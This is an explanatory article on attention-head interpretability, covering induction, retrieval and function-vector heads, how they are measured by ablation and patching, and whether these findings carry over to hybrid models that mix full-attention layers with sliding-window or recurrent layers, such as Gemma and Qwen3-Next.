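# Hybrid attention designs and whether attention-head findings carry over to them

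## What attention heads do in full-attention models, and why newer models change the layers

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. An attention head is a part of the model that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Most large language models use a network design called the transformer, in which every layer has a dozen or more heads. Since 2021, interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found heads with identifiable functions, such as repeating an earlier phrase or retrieving one fact from a long document.

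Nearly all of those findings come from models in which every layer uses full attention, where each token can attend to every earlier token. Many newer models are hybrids, which keep some full-attention layers and replace the rest with layers that need less compute. These are either sliding-window layers, in which each token sees only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, or recurrent layers, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Whether the older findings also apply to hybrids is largely an empirical question.

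### One attention head

Much later work on attention heads builds on the description of a transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The description centres on the residual stream, a vector at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents that token. Each layer reads the stream by multiplying it by learned matrices, computes a result, and adds it to the stream. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it, so a head in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream into logits, one number per token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

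Transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP works on each position separately, so only the attention layers move information between positions, and these are the layers that hybrids replace.

A head has four learned matrices. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i and d for the width of the head. The head then computes:

```
q_i  = W_Q x_i                                   query
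k_j  = W_K x_j                                   key
v_j  = W_V x_j                                   value

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d                          score
A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_im), over m ≤ i       attention weight (softmax)
h_i  = W_O Σ A_ij v_j, over j ≤ i                output, added to x_i
```

The score is large when the query at position i and the key at position j point the same way. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and exaggerates their differences, so scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The head averages the values with those weights, and W_O maps the average back into the stream. A sliding-window layer uses the same formulas but sums over a shorter range of positions.

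Substituting the first three lines into the last three leaves only two matrix products that matter. The product of W_Q and W_K (the query-key part) determines where the head attends, and the product of W_O and W_V (the output-value part) determines what it writes from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate computations. Researchers can freeze a head's attention weights and study only what it writes, and two heads with identical attention patterns can write quite different things. The separation is also useful for studying hybrids, because a window limits where a head can attend but does not change its output-value part.

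### The induction circuit on a short sequence

The best-understood mechanism in this literature requires two heads in different layers. If the text so far is "fox lamp tide fox", a reader who expects the sequence to repeat will guess "lamp" next. A single head acting on raw tokens has trouble making this prediction, because nothing in the token "lamp" itself shows that it followed "fox".

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing mark. At each position it attends to the token just before, and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. An induction head in a later layer then builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and its query from the current token. At position 4 the query amounts to "fox", and it meets these keys:

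| Position | Token | What the previous-token head wrote there | Match with "fox"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | no |
| 1 | fox | start marker | no |
| 2 | lamp | fox | yes |
| 3 | tide | lamp | no |
| 4 | fox | tide | no |

The induction head's keys depend on the preceding token, so most of the attention goes to position 2, which follows "fox", rather than to position 1, which holds it. The head's output-value part copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of "lamp". Elhage and colleagues observed that when no earlier copy exists, the head attends to the start marker and does nothing.

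The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never appeared next to each other in the training data. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained about the smallest model that can follow the rule, with two attention layers, one head each and no MLPs, and could read the rule directly from the weights. The first layer's attention scores favour the previous position, and the second layer's favour positions where the token retrieved by the first layer matches the current token. In a further simplified version, they proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these are enough, one for each head's attention and one for the output.

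The previous-token step looks back one token, so it fits within even a very short attention window, but the induction step may have to look back thousands of tokens.

### How researchers find heads of each type

In larger models the weights are much harder to interpret, so researchers run test texts through the model and score each head's behavior. The simplest score, used to find previous-token heads, is the average attention from each token to the one before it on ordinary text.

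Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by two measurable properties. One is prefix matching. The tester feeds in a sequence of random tokens, repeats it, and measures how much attention each token in the repeat gives to the token that followed its earlier copy. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the model has simply memorised the phrase. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a version with 50 random tokens and one repeat:

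```
induction score = Σ A(second copy of token i → first copy of token i+1), for i = 1 to 50
```

They average this over 1,000 random sequences and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.

The other property is copying, which means that the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Any head that does this is a copying head, whatever its attention pattern, and induction heads are one kind. To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues take the head's direct contribution to the logits, keep only the logits it raises above average, and compute how much of that increase goes to the attended token. They scale the result from −1 to 1. A head can score high on one property and low on the other. In a 40-layer model, they found a head that links words across English, French and German sentences. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and they guess that later layers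 process its output further before it affects the prediction.

Retrieval heads attend to a requested fact far back in the text and copy it into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one fact (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask for it. While the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token when two things hold: the token belongs to the needle, and the head's strongest attention at that moment falls on the same token inside the needle. Then

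```
retrieval score = (needle tokens the head earned credit for) / (tokens in the needle)
```

A head credited with nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over roughly 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at ten different depths. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1.

The score is still in use, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates it almost unchanged. However, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score counts only literal copying and may miss heads that find a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases or reasons about. A low count of retrieval heads in a new architecture could therefore mean either less retrieval or retrieval that the score does not detect.

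### Ablation and activation patching

A high score shows what a head does on a test text but not whether the model needs the head, so researchers intervene to find that out.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a constant, to see what the model can no longer do. The choice of constant matters because later layers may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, so setting the output to zero can push them into a state that did not occur in training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zeros, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies from prompt to prompt and keeps the rest.

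Olsson and colleagues mostly used another variant. They recorded every attention pattern in a normal run, then zeroed one head in a second run while holding all the patterns at their recorded values. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads move. But it hides the previous-token head's effect on where the induction head attends. With the previous-token head zeroed, the induction head still attends to "lamp" because its pattern is frozen. Two ablation studies of the same head can therefore disagree only because they used different variants.

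Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another prompt to test what it causes. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers can run the model on this sentence but replace one head's output with the output the same head gives when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" mostly disappears, the original output carried information the answer depends on. Wang and colleagues refined this method into path patching, which changes only what one chosen head passes to another chosen component. Researchers can use it to trace a circuit backwards from the answer, step by step.

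Function-vector heads are defined by an intervention. Their output carries the task shown by the examples in a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt with several worked examples such as "hot → cold, tall → short". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the method. In their version, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt for that task, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and patch the average into the head on the shuffled prompt. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer. Summing the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector, and adding that vector to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task. The patching search is slow and needs labelled tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average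 Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers another way to choose the heads, based on how far their outputs deviate from a mean-field prediction.

### What these methods found in full-attention models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which reflects how much the model gains from additional context. In models with two or more layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads, which depend on a two-layer circuit, formed in the same period. One-layer models cannot contain that circuit, and they showed no such rise.

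They then changed the architecture to see if the jump would move. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a learned blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key, so the layer does what a previous-token head would otherwise do. One-layer models with smeared keys did learn in context, and deeper models with smeared keys did so earlier in training than they did without them. Ablations also showed that almost all of the measured in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. But they ran no ablations on the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the evidence there is mostly correlational.

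Yin and Steinhardt later showed that the conclusion depended largely on how in-context learning was measured. In 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell no more than when they ablated random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads substantially reduced accuracy. The two sets hardly overlap (not at all in seven of the 12 models), though many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training. Researchers had used "in-context learning" for both the loss gap that Olsson and colleagues measured, which depends more on induction heads, and learning a task from examples, which depends more on function-vector heads.

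The most detailed account of a complete behaviour concerns GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues traced how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John to 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others move this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it. When Wang and colleagues fed names directly through the output-value parts of the three name movers, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. With the other attention heads mean-ablated and the MLPs left intact, the 26 heads preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

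Two findings from that work should make anyone cautious about moving head labels between models:

- The circuit contains induction heads that show both prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, yet here their output serves to signal where the repeated name first stood. A label from a test on random tokens does not settle what a head does in a particular task.
- When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A small effect from an ablation therefore does not mean that a head was idle.

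In their own completeness test, a targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so even this account leaves something out.

For long texts, the main evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who examined models from four families (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral). Between 45% and 73% of heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, around 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle test score to below 50, while masking 50 random heads did much less. With some retrieval heads masked, a model recovered only part of the needle, and with more masked, it gave fluent but false answers. Masking these heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, but barely affected performance on questions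 it could answer from what it had learned in training.

Of the numbers here, that small share is the most relevant to hybrid design. If one head in twenty does most of the exact long-range lookup, then most full-attention layers spend compute and memory on long-range access that few of their heads use.

### What full attention costs

When a model generates text, its attention layers store the keys and values of all earlier tokens so as not to recompute them at every step. This store is the KV cache. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, each 128 numbers wide. Every token therefore adds

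```
2 (key and value) × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 32 layers = 262,144 numbers
```

or 512 KiB at two bytes per number. Stretch such a model to a text of 131,072 tokens and the cache reaches 64 GiB, for one user and one conversation. The model's weights take up roughly 13 GiB at the same precision.

The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, lists how much each type of layer stores. Applied to the same 32-layer shape and the same text, its formulas give:

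| Layers | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|
| 32 full-attention layers | 64 GiB |
| 32 full-attention layers, with every four heads sharing keys and values | 16 GiB |
| 32 layers of multi-head latent attention (MLA) | 4.5 GiB |
| 8 full-attention and 24 sliding-window layers (window of 1,024 tokens) | 16.4 GiB |
| 8 full-attention and 24 recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) | 16.02 GiB |

The designs in the second and third rows store less data per token. MLA does this by computing the keys and values of all heads from one small shared vector per token. Both designs still store one entry per token in every layer. In the last two rows, only eight full-attention layers remain, and they account for almost all of the memory because the other layers add very little. Designers often combine the two approaches.

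Full attention also takes a lot of computation on long prompts. To read a prompt of 131,072 tokens, each full-attention head compares about 8.6 billion pairs of positions, and doubling the prompt's length quadruples that number. Each head then reads the whole cache again for every new token the model generates.

Sliding-window layers drop distant tokens, and layers with a fixed-size state cannot store each one separately, so neither kind has direct access to them. Hybrids keep a few full-attention layers to make up for this, and the Kuaishou team's measurements suggest why a few may be enough. In one of the team's hybrids, at 128,000 tokens, restricting the full-attention layers to the best-chosen 4% or so of text positions still covered about 82% of the attention weight and left retrieval almost as good as before. However, the positions were chosen by an oracle that already knew which ones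 mattered, while a working model has to find them first.

### Which models mix their layers, and how

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, compiled the layer counts below for several recurrent hybrids. They are his counts, not the developers'. The last column leaves out layers that do not move information between positions.

| Model (developer) | Layers with attention over the whole text | Recurrent layers | Attention share |
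|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B (Alibaba) | 12 | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B (Alibaba) | 15 | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 25% |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | 7, using MLA | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 26% |
| Ling 2.5 (Ant Group) | 1 in 8, using MLA | 7 in 8, Lightning Attention | 12.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | 6 | 23 Mamba-2 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | 8 | 40 Mamba-2 | 17% |

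Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss interleave full-attention layers with sliding-window ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA) in every layer. In DeepSeek-V4, some heads attend to entries that each pool several tokens.

Raschka warns that these models also differ in training data, size and much else, so a gap in quality or speed between two of them does not show the effect of the layer mix alone. Likewise, if a retrieval head turns up in Llama but not in Qwen3.5, the missing full-attention layers are only one of many possible reasons.

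### Four things that can happen to a known mechanism

Suppose a full-attention model performs some behaviour with a known set of heads, and a hybrid shows the same behaviour. There are four possibilities.

- The mechanism persists. Heads of the same type run the same algorithm at about the same relative depth.
- It relocates. The algorithm is the same, but the heads now sit in particular layers, for instance only in the few that still have full attention.
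- It splits across layer types. One kind of layer does one step and another kind does the next. The induction circuit is an obvious candidate, given how differently its two steps reach back.
- A different algorithm replaces it. The behaviour survives, but the old description no longer fits what happens inside.

Full-attention models already offer examples, or near-examples, of the last three outcomes, so none of them would be unusual. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. Since the depth of these heads can change with model size alone, a shift in depth is weak evidence about the architecture unless the comparison model is the same size. In the smeared-key models, the work is partly split, because the previous-token step is built into the layer and a head does only the matching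 step. As for replacement, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second way to do induction in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This produces the same prediction as the standard circuit, in which the earlier head passes on a token's identity instead of a position.

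These outcomes need different tests. Scoring every head in a hybrid can reveal persistence or relocation, but it can easily miss a split, because recurrent layers have no softmax pattern to score. If a recurrent layer does the previous-token step, a search of attention heads alone would find an induction head but no previous-token head feeding it. Establishing a split requires patching between layers of different types. Replacement is the hardest to establish, because a score may be low only because the metric requires literal copying or a particular attention pattern.

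### Studying one model to understand another

Much interpretability work uses a small open model as a stand-in for one that is larger, or whose weights and design are secret. How safe this is depends on how closely the two models are related. Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores head by head and found correlations above 0.8 between a base model and its descendants (versions with longer context, chat versions, and Mixtral, apparently built from Mistral 7B by duplicating its MLP layers), but below 0.1 between model families. The low correlation is partly expected, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary when two models are trained separately. The finding that retrieval heads exist and are few carried over to every family, but the list of which heads they are did not.

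A difference in model size alone also weakens the inference. Yin and Steinhardt found that the gap in importance between function-vector heads and induction heads widened in larger models, which they take as evidence against strong claims that all models share the same mechanisms. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from the model they had mapped, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that most affected the answer did not attend to the names.

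Hybrids add another difference between the stand-in and its target, and with an undisclosed model, perhaps nobody outside the company knows how large that difference is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This matters for KV-cache compression. Wu and colleagues argue that some methods lose facts because they discard what the retrieval heads need, but a list of heads to protect is useless if retrieval happens in other layers of the target. The target's answers don't show where retrieval happens, because a model could output "lamp" after the second "fox" by any of the four routes.

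## Sliding-window and full-attention layers in one model

Of all the layers hybrids combine with full attention, sliding-window layers differ from it the least, because they change only how far a head can attend. We can therefore tell from the formulas which known heads could work in a sliding-window layer. Experiments are needed to find which layers those heads form in during training, and a 2026 survey of every head in one model that mixes the two layer types used prompts too short to show this.

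### The window mask

A mask is a number M_ij that the layer adds to the attention score before the softmax. With w for the window size in tokens, the two kinds of layer differ only here:

```
full attention:   M_ij = 0 if j ≤ i,            −∞ otherwise
sliding window:   M_ij = 0 if i − w < j ≤ i,    −∞ otherwise

A_ij = exp(s_ij + M_ij) / Σ exp(s_im + M_im), over all m
```

Since exp(−∞) is zero, a token outside the window gets a weight of exactly zero, however well its key matches the query. The window covers the current token and the w − 1 tokens before it. (Some implementations leave the current token out of the count, which moves the edge by one.)

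### Ratios and window sizes

Google's open Gemma models have used this mix for three generations. Gemma 2 alternates the two kinds of layer, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer, starts with a sliding-window layer, and cuts the window to 1,024 tokens.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the tests behind these choices, all on text-only models. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. Perplexity barely changed as the number of sliding-window layers per full-attention layer rose from one to as many as seven. The window could also shrink considerably without hurting perplexity in two 2-billion-parameter models, one with a 1:1 ratio and one with 3:1. The KV cache for 32,000 tokens added 60% to the memory a 2-billion-parameter model needed with full attention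 in every layer, but less than 15% with a 3:1 ratio and a 1,024-token window.

These tests are good evidence about average prediction but weak evidence about retrieval. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a fact outside the window, and the model's loss on that token rises by 3 nats when it can no longer find the fact. The average loss then rises by only 0.003 nats, or about 0.3% in perplexity, which would be hard to see on a chart. The tested models also kept some full-attention layers, so any retrieval heads could have survived there. (Whether the window size affects when such heads form during training is a separate question.)

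Gemma 4 keeps the 5:1 ratio except in its smallest model, E2B, which has a 4:1 ratio (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The window is 512 tokens in E2B and E4B and 1,024 in the 26B and 31B models (jianyuh, *Gemma 4*, 2026). The 31B model has 50 sliding-window layers and 10 full-attention layers (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*).

Other developers have chosen different window sizes. OpenAI's gpt-oss alternates full attention with 128-token windows. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) describes this design and scales it up for a hardware study. The experimental models in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) use 512-token windows and a 3:1 ratio. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) notes that RecurrentGemma's attention layers have 2,048-token windows.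 Its other layers are recurrent, so the model has no full-attention layers.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in October 2026, also has a 2,048-token window. The table in Meta Superintelligence Labs' *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives two sliding-window layers per full-attention layer, but the text gives three. The text is probably right, because the model's 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not of three.

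### What a head can reach

The mask allows a previous-token head in any layer with a window of at least two tokens. An induction or retrieval head in a sliding-window layer with a window of w tokens works only if its target is less than w tokens away.

Suppose the window is 1,024 tokens and a text has "fox" at position 1,000 and "lamp" at position 1,001. When "fox" appears again, the induction head should attend to "lamp", whether 300 or 3,000 tokens have passed.

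| | "fox" returns at 1,300 | "fox" returns at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance back to "lamp" | 299 | 2,999 |
| Positions a sliding-window head can attend to | 277 to 1,300 | 2,977 to 4,000 |
| Can a sliding-window induction head find "lamp"? | yes | no |
| Positions a full-attention head can attend to | 0 to 1,300 | 0 to 4,000 |
| Can a full-attention induction head find "lamp"? | yes | yes |

A previous-token head works the same way in either kind of layer. At position 1,001, it can record that the previous token was "fox" for later layers to use. A sliding-window layer can therefore perform the first step of long-range induction, but the second step, attending back to that position from a distant repeat of "fox", needs full attention. In Gemma 3, the first full-attention layer is the sixth, so no induction head in an earlier layer can match a repeat 3,000 tokens back.

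Induction heads in full-attention models put their attention on the start marker when there is nothing to copy. In a sliding-window layer, the start marker is out of reach after w tokens, but the attention weights must still sum to one over the recent tokens still in the window. The attention sinks in gpt-oss avoid this by adding a learned term to each head's softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one.

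Short windows do have an advantage for the matches they can reach, because fewer tokens compete. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse a single softmax lookup with one relevant token and N distractors, whose scores vary independently and normally with standard deviation σ. The best distractor improves as N grows. To keep accuracy high, the relevant token's score must therefore rise roughly as

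```
σ √(2 ln N)
```

For N = 1,024 this is about 3.7σ, and for N = 131,072 about 4.9σ. A sliding-window head never has more than w − 1 competing tokens, while a full-attention head needs a larger margin as the text grows. These numbers are only a guide, because real attention scores are not independent, and Ghaffari and colleagues stress that N should count only the tokens a head could plausibly confuse with the right one.

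### Why a relay is not a lookup

Windows in successive layers overlap, so information can travel further than one window. A head in one layer can copy it forward by up to w − 1 positions and a head in the next layer can copy it forward again, so L sliding-window layers can move it up to L(w − 1) positions. Five layers with 1,024-token windows can move it up to 5,115 positions, enough to cover the 3,000-token gap in the example.

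This does not solve the induction problem, though. To carry "lamp" from position 1,001 to position 4,000, a head at about position 2,024 would first have to copy it. But nothing at position 2,024 indicates that "fox" will return. The query there comes from that position's own residual stream, and about a thousand other pairs of neighbouring tokens are equally good candidates. To cover them all, the relay would have to store every pair in one fixed-width vector, then do so again at the next hop while adding new pairs.

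Full attention avoids this because every key stays available, so the query at position 4,000 can select among them once the model has reached the second "fox". In a stack of sliding-window layers, the model has to select which information to carry forward before it reaches that token.

Relays work well for information that will probably be useful whatever comes next, such as the language of the text or who is speaking. They can also prepare for a later lookup. For example, sliding-window heads could gather information from the words of a short fact at its last token, where a full-attention head could read it all at once.

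### Position encoding also differs between the layers

The mask is not the only difference between the two kinds of layer in most recent models. Many models represent word order with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the d coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product only the difference between the two positions remains. Pair m, counting from 0, contributes

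```
|q_m| |k_m| cos(φ_m + θ_m (i − j)),    with θ_m = base^(−2m/d)
```

where φ_m is the angle between the query and key pairs before rotation. The first pair turns one radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly. A larger base slows the later pairs further, which helps a head compare tokens that are far apart.

| Model | Sliding-window layers | Full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE, base 10,000 |
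| Gemma 3 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE, base 1 million |
| Gemma 4 | RoPE, base 10,000 | p-RoPE, a quarter of the pairs rotate, base 1 million |
| Muse Glimmer | RoPE, base 500,000 | no position encoding (NoPE) |

In Gemma 3, the same weights would therefore give different attention patterns in the two layer types, even on a prompt short enough that both masks let the head attend to everything. For two tokens 300 positions apart, the pair halfway down the list turns by 3 radians (172 degrees) in a sliding-window layer, so a match between the tokens lowers the attention score. In a full-attention layer the pair turns by only 0.3 radians (17 degrees), so the match raises the score by almost its full amount.

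The Gemma 3 team also trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens and extended the three larger models to 128,000 at the end by rescaling RoPE in the full-attention layers by a factor of 8. Google DeepMind says the process is similar to positional interpolation, which divides every position by the factor. If so, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions in those layers now turns by only an eighth of a radian per token. Moving one token back then lowers its cosine from 1 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 in a sliding-window layer. A previous-token head has to distinguish the previous token from its neighbours, which seems easier in Gemma 3's sliding-window layers.

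Gemma 4 goes further by using p-RoPE, which Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4* describes as RoPE with the low frequencies pruned. The fastest quarter of the dimension pairs still rotate, and with a base of 1 million, the slowest of these completes a full turn in about 200 tokens. The other three quarters don't rotate, so they compare content the same way at any distance, which suits a retrieval head.

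Muse Glimmer's full-attention layers have no position encoding and rely on positional information that the sliding-window layers write to the residual stream. A previous-token head in a full-attention layer would therefore have much less positional information to use. A previous-token head in a sliding-window layer probably feeds a long-range induction head in a full-attention layer, but none of these reports tests this.

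Gemma 4 also uses the keys as the values in its full-attention layers, except in E2B and E4B. In the standard induction circuit, the key at "lamp" has to carry the information that the previous token was "fox", and the value has to carry the information that the current token is "lamp", so one vector must now carry both. The circuit is still possible, because W_Q can pick out one part of the vector and W_O another, but the parts of a head that determine where it attends and what it writes are no longer fully separate.

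This account fits the 37.5% reduction in KV cache that Google DeepMind reports. The three quarters of each key that never rotate are identical to the same part of the value, so the model can store them once. Only the rotating quarter needs two copies, so each token takes 1.25 vectors instead of 2.

A different constraint applies in E2B and E4B, which share the KV cache across 20 of 35 and 18 of 42 layers, respectively. An induction head that reuses keys from an earlier layer can match only on what a previous-token head wrote before that layer.

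### The survey of Gemma-2-2B

Gemma 2 is the simplest case because its two layer types share one position encoding and differ only in the mask. The 2-billion-parameter model has 26 layers with 8 heads each, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* examines all 208 heads. The paper ranks the heads by how far each head's output departs from a prediction based on its average attention between types of token, then compares this ranking with a standard induction score measured on repeated random tokens.

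Four of the top fifteen heads are induction heads. L15H0 (layer 15, head 0) has a score of 0.94, the highest in the model. The other three are L17H3 at 0.37, L22H4 at 0.35 and L4H4 at 0.33. On ordinary text, L15H0 does very little that is unusual, and it ranks 203rd of 208 heads when the deviation is measured at individual tokens. GPT-2's induction heads also do little until something in the text repeats.

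The survey does not give layer types, but they can be inferred from the alternating pattern. Two of the four heads are in even-numbered layers and two are in odd-numbered ones, so two use sliding-window attention and two use full attention, whichever type comes first. If Gemma 2 starts with a sliding-window layer, as Gemma 3 does, L4H4 and L22H4 are the sliding-window heads, and L15H0 and L17H3 are the full-attention heads. The top fifteen heads also divide almost evenly, with seven in even-numbered layers and eight in odd-numbered ones.

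It would be easy to conclude that the window makes no difference to where induction heads form. The data cannot support that. The survey's text came in inputs of 512 tokens, and Gemma 2's window is 4,096. For any position i below 4,096, the condition i − w < j holds for every earlier token, so the two masks are the same:

```
i < w   →   sliding-window mask = full-attention mask
```

On a 512-token input, every layer of Gemma 2 effectively uses full attention. Training on longer texts may still have given the two layer types different weights, but a short prompt never requires a head to attend over long distances. L4H4 and L15H0 can both be induction heads at a distance of 50 tokens, even though only one of them can work at 5,000.

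The repeated-token test has the same limit. The second copy would have to start at least 4,097 tokens after the first to put a match outside Gemma 2's sliding window, but Yin and Steinhardt's version repeats after 50. With the copies that far apart, every sliding-window head's score would have to drop to exactly zero. The full-attention heads might keep their scores, or a different set of heads might take over at long distances.

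The problem depends on the window size, so the same prompt can be too short for one model and long enough for another. A 500-token prompt is long enough for gpt-oss, whose window is 128 tokens. In Gemma 3, prompts under 1,024 tokens do not show the effect of the sliding-window mask, but the two types of layer still differ in position encoding. If induction heads were concentrated in one type of layer on such prompts, the window would not be the only possible reason.

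### What longer prompts show

Few attention-head studies of these models appear to report results by layer type. The closest evidence is that *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) looked for retrieval heads in Gemma 3 12B and 27B, among other models, on prompts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Nearly all of these prompts are longer than Gemma 3's sliding window.

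Their test, NoLiMa, hides a fact that answers the question only if the model understands what it means. In one illustration the answer is a person's name, Yuki, and the relevant head attends to "Eiffel Tower". The usual retrieval score almost vanishes on such questions. The best head's average falls from 0.97 on a literal needle test to 0.03, because the attended token no longer matches the output. Gema and colleagues therefore score what each head writes. With u for the vector that turns the residual stream into the answer token's logit, the token at position j contributes

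```
A_ij (u · W_O v_j)
```

They summed this over the needle and subtracted the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere. To check the score, they replaced the queries of the 50 top-scoring heads with constant averages, so that their attention no longer depended on the question. For both Gemma models, the overlap between generated and correct answers fell to nearly zero.

The paper gives layer numbers but not layer types, which can be worked out from the Gemma 3 pattern. Counting from 0, the full-attention layers are 5, 11, 17, 23, 29, 35, 41, 47, 53 and 59, up to each model's depth. In the 12B model, the ten best heads are in layers 0, 35, 41 and 47, all of which except layer 0 have full attention. In the 27B model, correcting for what later layers do to a head's output identified two more heads, both in layer 11, which also has full attention. Only one layer in six has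 full attention, so heads chosen without regard to layer type would rarely be this concentrated in full-attention layers.

This is the best sign so far that retrieval heads in a sliding-window hybrid move to the full-attention layers. It is still indirect:

- The layer-0 heads did not show up when Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time in the 12B model. They suggest that the score may overrate heads that early, or that other heads make up for the loss of any single one.
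- Patching put its top ten heads in layers 35 to 45, mostly near layer 41. Layer 45 has a sliding window. A head there could still matter by passing on what a full-attention head had already brought close, without retrieving anything itself.
- Many needles were within reach. If the prompt lengths and needle positions are evenly spaced, the needle is less than 1,024 tokens from the end in roughly 40% of the trials.

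Splitting those trials by distance to the needle would be a clean test. Both layer types could retrieve near needles directly, but only the full-attention layers could do so for far ones. If heads in sliding-window layers scored well on near needles and poorly on far ones, that would show that each layer type's role in retrieval depends on distance, which the pooled score hides.

Some studies leave out the sliding-window heads. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examines how models count items in a long text, and scores each head by its attention to the next item on the list. It covers all 1,152 heads of a Qwen model but only the 56 full-attention heads of a Gemma model. This is a sensible way to find long-range heads, but it cannot show how much the sliding-window layers contribute to the counting.

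A comparison of Gemma with Llama, which has full attention in every layer, has a similar limit. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) restricted trained models to a fraction of their attention, down to a twentieth of the usual query-key pairs, on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. It restricted every layer of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but only the full-attention layers of Gemma 3, since the others already had windows. In all three families, the models tolerated heavier cuts on longer texts.

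Like Llama's, Gemma's few full-attention layers seem able to do without most of their connections on long texts. But Nawrot and colleagues measured task accuracy, which does not identify the heads responsible for it.

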